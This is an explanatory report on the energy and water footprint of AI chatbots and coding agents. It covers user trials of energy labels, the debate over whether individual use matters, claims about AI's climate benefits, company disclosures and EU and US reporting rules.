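An energy label can strongly affect which model people choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large model and a small one. Showing them the models' energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the small one by more than 12. If, hypothetically, a fifth of people would have chosen the small model anyway, multiplying the odds by 12 would raise that share to three-quarters.

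People who chose the small, "green" model wrote much the same prompts as the others, so the choice did not lead them to use it more freely. But they were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people judged the answers by what they expected of the model.

People become less willing to save energy when it means waiting longer. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 computer science students a chatbot with a normal mode and five slower "eco modes". Students chose the mildest, which took about twice as long per token, in roughly 45 per cent of interactions, and the strictest, which took ten times as long, in under 5 per cent. Students who cared more about the environment were keener at first but also gave up on the eco modes when the waits grew long. The normal mode handled one request at a time, unlike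 a large commercial service, so the experiment's trade-off was harsher than a real one.

Awareness alone did little to reduce use in a trial of a browser extension that displayed the energy and water used by each ChatGPT question. *GPTFootprint* (Graves, Larrieu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on nine students for a week. Several felt guilty and four used ChatGPT less, but the group's total number of questions rose by 18.6 per cent. Some had job applications or essays to write. The group was too small for the rise to mean much, but there was no sign of a large fall. The extension also greatly overstated energy use, assuming 2.9 Wh per question, about ten times later estimates.

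Patkar and colleagues got a better result by combining energy figures with an easy alternative. Eleven people spent five days with a chatbot that let them switch between three models. They used the most efficient one for 56 per cent of their 278 prompts, but did not shorten their prompts. The researchers estimate that the group used 165 Wh, compared with 309 Wh if everyone had always used the largest model. That comparison overstates the saving, because many people would not have always used the largest model anyway. Even the full estimated saving was only 2.6 Wh per person per day, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 16 minutes.

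### The argument against worrying

Andy Masley, Hannah Ritchie and the writer Benjamin Todd have each argued that people need not feel guilty about chatbots. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A chat answer uses little energy.
2. That amount is tiny beside the rest of what a person uses.
3. People have limited time and money for helping the environment, and should spend them where the effect is largest.
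4. Avoiding chatbots is therefore a poor way to help.

Masley puts the average American's electricity use at about 30 kWh a day. Fifty short answers at 0.34 Wh each would add 0.06 per cent to that. Todd, quoted by Couch, similarly estimates that 100 prompts a day at 2 mL each use about 0.01 per cent of the water an average American uses daily. The newsletter dantaylorwatt quotes Masley calling the prevention of ChatGPT searches "a hopelessly useless lever" for the climate movement, and Ritchie saying she has "stopped worrying about it".

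Masley limits his claim to personal chatbot use. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, he says he expects AI to become a very large part of electricity demand and wants much stricter regulation of the companies.

### Where an answer is no longer small

A short text answer uses little energy, and people who advise against using AI agree. In ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), Kaveh Madani, a co-author of the UN University report on AI's footprint, compares a text answer to running an efficient light bulb for two and a half minutes, which is about 0.4 Wh for a 10-watt bulb. He still advises people to avoid AI whenever they can. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much energy an answer uses but draw different conclusions about whether to use AI.

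Madani estimates that a complex video uses about 420 Wh, enough to run a 10 W bulb for 42 hours. Masley accepts that such videos are an exception. He criticised an example in MIT Technology Review in which someone organising a charity run uses 2.9 kWh to ask 15 questions and make 10 images and three short videos. The magazine did not point out that the videos account for 98 per cent of this. With newer estimates of 67 Wh for an everyday clip, 1.2 Wh for an image and 0.34 Wh for an answer, the total falls to about 220 Wh, but the videos still account for 92 per cent.

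Coding agents are the other exception. Couch estimated that his median working day with them used 1,300 Wh, which he compared to running the dishwasher an extra time or keeping a second refrigerator. He decided not to cut back, but thought this use justified donating to clean-energy groups.

The software developer Wickham, a still heavier user, spent $5,871 on coding agents in about six months. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (2026), he estimated the energy per token for Kimi K3, an open model, and assumed that other models' energy use is proportional to their price. That gave 0.2 kWh per dollar and about 2,200 kWh a year, a tenth of his household's electricity use.

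Wickham's estimate is probably too high. Competition keeps the prices of open models near cost, but the closed models he mostly used may have higher profit margins. Applying Couch's factors to Wickham's token counts gives at least 650 kWh a year, or 3 per cent of his household's electricity. Both figures are far above the few kilowatt-hours a year that ordinary chat uses.

### What the use is compared with

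The second premise depends on whose carbon footprint AI use is compared with. Wickham's agents emitted an estimated 780 kg of carbon dioxide a year, only 3 per cent as much as his 45 flights. The same 780 kg would be a much larger share of the footprint of someone who never flies. The comparison therefore makes AI use look smallest for the people who consume most.

Comparisons are more useful for finding what to change. While doing the sums, Wickham noticed that his garden irrigation uses 240,000 litres of water a year, 42 times his estimate for the agents, and decided to look into it.

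AI's share of someone's total also doesn't show how much AI adds, because an answer often replaces another activity. An answer that saves five minutes of searching on a 30-watt laptop avoids 2.5 Wh and uses about 0.3 Wh. If it replaces a cookbook or mental arithmetic, nearly all its energy is extra. Computer scientist Sasha Luccioni gives these two uses as examples of pointless AI use in the ABC News article. Most of the energy used by agents is probably extra too, at least for people like Couch, who runs two or three agents at once during a normal working day instead of finishing early.

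### Whether effort should go elsewhere

Critics focus most on the third premise. Innes (2026) sets out both sides in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*. He agrees that the emissions from one text question are small, but fears that people use this to dismiss the total. A reader of Ritchie's newsletter compared chatbots to fast fashion, where each purchase has a small effect, but purchases add up and signal demand to companies.

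The large number of questions people ask does not make any one of them worse for the environment. A single question is very unlikely to make a company order another server, but because that purchase would be large, the question's expected effect is roughly its share of the electricity. Chatbots' total energy use is also small, which supports Masley's claim that AI's energy demand would hardly change if everyone stopped using them.

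A stronger objection is that using a chatbot signals demand, and a popular chatbot helps a company raise money for training and new data centres. Neither the figures per answer nor the 2 per cent share includes the electricity these will use. Nobody has measured how much of that investment depends on ordinary chat, so Masley's claim is well supported for the electricity that answers use but not for the growth that chatbots help to finance. Cancelling a subscription probably signals lower demand more clearly than asking fewer questions.

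Other critics care about habits. Luccioni argues that small choices should be consistent even when each saves little, so using ChatGPT for multiplication goes "against the trend" for someone who recycles and eats a vegan diet. The Prindle Institute (2026) adds that accusing AI's critics of hypocrisy does not make AI's water use harmless. If golf courses also waste water, both may be bad. This is a fair reply to anyone who says AI's impact doesn't count, but Masley's point is about priorities. Someone can accept that a chat answer does slight harm and still have better things to campaign about for an hour.

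Concern about companies' responsibility mostly supports Masley's conclusion, though it is often presented as an objection to him. Stamps (2026), in *The Machine Behind the Machine*, says that a BP advertising campaign in the early 2000s popularised the personal carbon footprint, which drew attention away from producers. Gilbert (2025), writing for Cambridge's Bennett School, and Innes, in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use’s environmental impact*, both want attention on AI developers instead of individual users. Luccioni objects in the ABC News article that companies are building generative AI into tools people already used, which makes it hard to avoid. That is a good reason to demand a way to turn it off, but it does not make abstaining more effective.

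The remaining disagreement is about politics. Personal restraint could matter far more than the electricity it saves if it makes people more likely to demand rules for data centres, but it could do harm if it lets them feel they have done their part. None of the trials of energy labels measured either effect.

### Multiplying by billions

Innes multiplies 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day by Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt and gets 600 MWh a day, which he compares to the household electricity use of a small city. The arithmetic is correct, and planners need totals like this. But the total is a poor guide to whether one person should cut back, because it covers 900 million weekly users, while the city has perhaps a few hundred thousand people.

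A fair comparison counts the same number of people for both activities. Those 600 MWh come to 0.67 Wh per user per day. If each of the 900 million users also watched a 100-watt television for an hour a day, the televisions would use 90,000 MWh, 150 times as much as ChatGPT. The ratio is the same for one user, since both totals are multiplied by the same 900 million.

Innes also warns about a couple of billion people sending "a hundred or so" prompts a day. That would be 80 times as many prompts as ChatGPT receives, and by his own figures, weekly users average fewer than three a day.

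*Carbon Reporting Practices in the NHS*, a paper on Britain's National Health Service, estimates the emissions from chatbot use in general practice. It assumes that 20 per cent of the 403 million appointments a year involve one chatbot prompt, and that each prompt emits 4.32 g of carbon dioxide. The total is 349 tonnes a year, but a patient who drives to the surgery in a car that emits 170 g per kilometre produces as much as one prompt in about 25 metres.

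The figure per prompt is also doubtful. Google's median prompt causes about 0.09 g of CO2e with location-based accounting, which would reduce the total to 7.5 tonnes. Multiplying by hundreds of millions turns even a small error in the per-prompt figure into a large difference in the total, which can be mistaken for an important finding.

### Whether AI's climate benefits offset its cost

Companies and some researchers argue that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. Google has said that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. The IEA concluded in 2025 that, under the right conditions, using AI in the energy sector could prevent far more emissions than AI's electricity use causes. If chatbots also prevented more emissions than they caused, using them more might help the climate.

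In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for campaign groups, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight sources, including the IEA, Microsoft and Google. By his count, 150 concerned "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind power or finds vegetation in satellite images. The other four concerned general chatbots and similar tools, and all came from one Microsoft document. He found no case in which a tool such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

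Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. Joshi traced Google's figure of 5 to 10 per cent to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google also reported that its solar mapping tool had helped its partners reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times the tool's own emissions. The 6 million tonnes were the full benefit of the solar panels, including those that people would have installed without the tool.

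Joshi's figure of 97 per cent partly reflects his definitions, since he classed narrow uses of language models, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI. He also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, so a large benefit from a chatbot would count the same as a trivial one. A benefit claimed without a citation may still be real. His main point still holds, because hardly any of the sources claim that general chatbots cut emissions.

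Other kinds of AI do have some real benefits. Institute for Research Software's *Hidden Figures, Hidden Costs* cites AI weather models, which produce forecasts with less energy than conventional simulations. But these models work equally well whether or not anyone uses ChatGPT, so their savings cannot justify a chatbot's electricity use. A full balance must also count harmful uses. Joshi notes that fossil fuel companies use AI to speed up exploration and extraction. Changemakr's *Dangerous consequences* similarly argues that looking only at data centres' electricity use helps the IEA make its favourable case.

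### Which advice saves most

Most published lists of tips do not rank them. Rough savings, counting a 300-token answer as 0.34 Wh, are:

| Advice | Likely saving each time (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Skip a short AI video | 70, or several hundred at high resolution |
| Start a fresh agent session for each unrelated task | 40, but anywhere from almost 0 to 200 |
| Turn reasoning off when a question doesn't need it | 1 to 3 |
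| Use a smaller model for a short answer | up to 0.3 |
| Ask for an answer half as long | 0.2 |
| Don't send a separate "thank you" | 0.03 in a short chat |
| Cut 100 words from a prompt | 0.001 |

The second figure, 37 Wh per task, comes from applying Couch's energy factors to the drop in cached reads that Vartziotis and colleagues calculated for fresh sessions. The range is wide because nobody has measured how much energy commercial models use for re-reading.

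Choosing a smaller model matters more for agents than the table suggests, because an agent writes far more text than a chatbot. The choice saves energy only if the smaller model can do the job.

Advice to stop being polite to chatbots gets far more attention than it deserves. *Greening GenAI*, a paper on universities, suggests that people stop greeting and thanking chatbots, though it adds that politeness itself is not the main issue. Adding "please" to a prompt uses almost no extra energy, because reading a token takes at most about a 150th of the energy of writing one. A separate "thank you" uses more, because the model writes a reply. At the end of a long agent session, it also makes the model re-read the whole conversation, which could take around 6 Wh for 150,000 tokens by Couch's factors.

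Someone who only chats with a model would save very little energy by following all this advice. Twenty short answers and three reasoning answers a day use about 21 Wh. Halving that would save less than 4 kWh a year, about as much as Wickham's house in Houston uses in an hour and a half.

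## Disclosure, energy ratings and legal duties

AI companies could settle much of the uncertainty about energy use, because they run the servers and know how many tokens they generate. As of December 2026, some of the figures they publish cover a query, some the training of a model, and others all of a company's activities in a year.

| Company | Published figures | What they cover | What is missing |
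|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh per median Gemini prompt (May 2025); yearly environmental report | A query; the company | Token counts, heavy prompts, agent tasks |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh per average ChatGPT query (June 2025) | A query | Method, model, answer length, company emissions |
| Anthropic | None | – | Any figure for a query, a model or the company |
| Microsoft | Yearly company emissions | The company | Energy per answer from its own assistants |
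| Meta | Training energy and emissions for Llama models; yearly company report | A model; the company | Energy per answer |
| Mistral | 1.14 g of emissions and 45 mL of water per 400-token answer; 20,400 tonnes for Mistral Large 2 | A query; a model | Electricity use |

OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students that the company last updated in June 2026, cites an outside estimate from Epoch AI of about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. It does not mention Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh. OpenAI says on the page that energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4 "aren't yet published", but gives no reason or publication date.

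Anthropic's main statement on energy, *Covering electricity price increases* (February 2026), is about electricity prices. It forecasts that training a single leading model will soon take gigawatts of power, and that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity over the next several years. Neither figure measures how much electricity Anthropic uses.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that neither company had disclosed its emissions, promised to reach net zero or published a sustainability report. Anthropic had joined Frontier, a group of companies that pay for carbon removal. Lenta.ru's *Ущерб экологии от работы ИИ-компаний назвали колоссальным* (2026), a Russian summary of the same article, contrasts the two with Google and Microsoft, which report their emissions. *The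 Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, November 2026) reports that Anthropic was relying on gas to power its planned data centres and saying little about the effect on the climate.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 developers on how much they disclose, lists ten that published none of the key information about environmental impact. Google and Mistral are among the ten, although both had published figures for the impact of a single answer that summer. The index covers how models are built, which probably explains why Google's figure for serving prompts did not count. Mistral's study did include training, but the index may have assessed a different model. AI21 Labs is also on the list, even though it was one of the most open companies about what happens to its models after release.

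### Promises about electricity bills

Most of the energy commitments that AI companies made in 2026 concern who pays for power. In January Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge its AI data centres the full cost of new power plants, transmission lines and grid upgrades, and OpenAI made a similar pledge a week later, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Microsoft presented its pledge as a response to local opposition. A Bloomberg analysis that Willison (2026) quotes had found that wholesale electricity in areas near data centres cost up to 267 per cent more than five years earlier.

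Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, to bring new power generation online to match their use, and to cut their demand at peak times. Where new generation is not yet running, the company will work with utilities to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the increase. This will require detailed figures on its data centres' electricity use, but it has not promised to publish them or to make the new power low-carbon.

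The pledges cover only some of the companies' computing. Anthropic's firm promises apply to data centres it develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing buildings, it is still "exploring further ways" to address price effects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pledge of 5 November 2026 applies to future American campuses that it owns and operates.

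OpenAI says it will publish a yearly report on water and project-related energy use at a planned data centre in Pike County, Ohio. In an August 2026 letter to the governor of Texas, OpenAI (2026) also offered the state and local communities information about its projects' electricity and water use. These totals will help residents and grid planners, but nobody could use them to calculate energy per answer unless OpenAI also reported how many tokens each site generated and how much of the electricity went into training.

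### The argument for disclosure

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy leads to misinformation. When companies publish little, journalists and officials rely on researchers' rough estimates, and people drop the caveats when they repeat the numbers. Overestimates make AI companies look worse than they are, which Luccioni and colleagues believe makes the companies even less open.

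As their first evidence, they sorted 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 into three groups. For the first group, developers reported energy use or emissions directly. For the second, they released enough for outsiders to make an estimate, such as the amount of computing used in training or the model itself. For the third, they did neither. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's models, and by early 2025 most new models were in the third group.

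In May 2025, 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, went through models with no environmental disclosure. Another 14 per cent went through models that outsiders could assess, and 2 per cent through one model with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and ChatGPT's own traffic does not pass through it. Direct disclosure usually covers training, so even people using Llama would not learn from it how much energy an answer takes, though researchers can download the model and measure it.

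The paper's third piece of evidence is a review of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 gave the old figure of 3 Wh per query or repeated the claim that a query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Only five called for caution or more transparency. The count shows that weak numbers spread easily, but it is weaker evidence of why they do. De Vries had published his estimate with warnings, and many of the articles left them out.

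Companies usually justify secrecy by pointing to competition. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies list their ingredients and drug makers disclose side effects, yet both industries remain competitive. The comparison is not quite fair, because energy per token says a lot about a company's costs. Suppose a company disclosed that it uses 1 Wh per 1,000 output tokens. A rival could run Microsoft's formula backwards, assuming a 7.1 kW server and a PUE of 1.2:

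tokens per second = 1.2 ÷ 3.6 × 7.1 × 1,000 ÷ 1 ≈ 2,400

The rival could then use the approximate cost of such a server to estimate the company's cost per token and profit margin. Google's published median does not allow this calculation because it comes without token counts. The concern is a reason to let independent auditors see the details, or to publish them after a delay, but it does not justify withholding yearly totals for electricity use and emissions.

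Luccioni and colleagues make four recommendations:

- **Developers** should measure and report energy and emissions at each stage, with the hardware, location and method.
- **Customers** should ask for these figures in contracts and include them in their own emissions accounts.
- **Standards bodies** should set rules for checking the figures, with location-based emissions as the required method.
- **Governments** should make reporting compulsory, possibly as a condition of access to stock markets or public funding.

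The second could work fastest, because a government department or large firm can refuse to sign a contract without the data, but it helps only if enough buyers insist on the same measure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires developers to record a model's energy use. The relevant duties took effect in August 2025 and apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Annex XI requires technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Developers who do not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used.

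The law firm White & Case's summary, *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, describes the required disclosure as a "breakdown" of energy consumption, but the annex does not require that much detail and does not mention energy per token or per answer. The clause directly follows one on the computing power and time used for training, so a developer could reasonably report only the training energy.

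The public does not see the documentation. According to the European Commission, developers must supply technical information to companies that build products on their models, and give documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The EU AI Act's list for authorities includes energy, but its minimum list for other companies, in *Annex XII*, does not. Authorities must keep trade secrets in the documents confidential. Developers who release their models under free, open licences are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. That exemption matters less for energy, because researchers can test open models themselves.

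The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, and its signatories commit to keeping the documentation up to date. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the same duty and the same option of estimating energy use from computing resources.

Even with a published training figure, readers could tell little about the energy used per answer. Meta's Llama 4 Scout took 3,500 megawatt-hours to train, according to Luccioni and colleagues. If it generated 10 billion answers, training would add 0.35 Wh to each, about as much as generating a short answer uses. With 100 billion answers, training would add 0.035 Wh to each. The Act's energy clause does not require disclosure of the number of answers or the energy used to generate them.

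The EU's recent amendments do not seem to have changed this duty. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, which reports on a 2026 Commission consultation, still lists it as an obligation. The Commission asked how to measure energy during use as well as training, and will use the consultation to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

Such a label would reflect the energy used per answer more closely than anything now in the Act, but the result would depend on the test. Benchmarks that send one request at a time, as AI Energy Score does, greatly overstate the energy a busy service uses per request, so a label for chatbots would need to specify the answer length and batch size. Agents would need a separate test with long, cached conversations.

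### Ratings for European data centres

A second set of EU rules applies to data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report energy and other data to a European database. The public can see only combined results, on the Commission's online dashboard. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that the reporting has already caused difficulties over confidentiality and commercially sensitive data.

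The next step is a public label for each data centre, like those on fridges. The European Commission published the rules on 21 September 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that they had to pass two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, before taking effect.

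Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft. The scheme covers sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, apart from those that support defence and civil protection. Each receives two grades from A to G:

| Measure | Grade A | Grade G |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 or less | More than 1.90 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.10 or less | More than 1.00 |

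The label also shows where the electricity comes from, whether the operator's purchases support new power plants, and how far the site can adjust its demand or reuse its waste heat. The European database will issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

Separate grades for energy and water make it harder for operators to hide a trade-off between the two. A site that matched Google's 2024 worldwide averages, a PUE of 1.09 and 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, would get an A for energy and a G for water. The label will also help planners compare sites in the same region.

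The rating will show little about how much energy an answer uses. Cutting the PUE from 1.90 to 1.15 reduces the electricity used per answer by about 40 per cent if the servers stay the same, but larger batches can cut the chips' energy per token by much more. Two sites graded A could therefore differ in energy per answer by more than the whole PUE scale covers because they run their models differently, and a site full of idle servers could still get an A. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier draft, which contained no measure of how efficient the computing equipment is.

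The Commission could add such a measure, along with audits of the reported data, in its first review, due by the end of 2028. It is also preparing minimum performance standards. Comments close on 14 December, and a proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026).

### Reporting in the United States

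The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's energy clause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares, adopted climate reporting rules in 2024 but stopped defending them in court in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore sell shares to the public without having to report emissions under those rules.

California passed a broader law in 2023, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their emissions, with the first reports due in 2026. Business groups challenged it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough revenue to be covered, but the law requires them to report total emissions, not energy use per model or per answer.

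When an AI company rents its computers, much of the emissions from their electricity may count as supplier emissions. The Californian law requires companies to report emissions from their own fuel and purchased electricity first, and those from suppliers later. In the first year, a company that owns its data centres could therefore report high emissions while a rival that rents reports almost none, even if both produce the same number of answers.

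### Standards for measuring AI

No single international standard yet covers AI's environmental footprint. Luccioni and colleagues list parallel work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the OECD and the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, and warn that formal standards may take years. One that already exists is the foundation's measure of software carbon intensity, which ISO adopted in 2024:

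carbon per unit of work = (energy × grid carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ number of units

The formula gives a location-based emissions total of 0.093 g for Google's median prompt. It covers both electricity and hardware manufacture, but whoever reports the figure chooses the unit. One company could report emissions per token and another per user, and both would comply. Comparing them would require a common unit, such as an answer of fixed length or a completed agent task.

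Claims that AI prevents emissions fall under a different standard, L.1480, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It requires a company to define what would have happened without the technology and to account for rebound. To apply it to its solar mapping tool, Google would have to exclude panels that people would have installed anyway.

Governments have relied on voluntary cooperation to spread these methods. In February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose website offers guides and measuring tools. *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026), a policy primer, considers ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and recommends voluntary labels. These are easier to introduce than regulation, but companies with the worst figures have the least reason to adopt them.

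Outsiders continue to make their own estimates. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, an open method that gives a range for the energy use of closed models. Customers can use a range like this to plan or to compare suppliers, but only the companies' own electricity and token records could show whether it is right.
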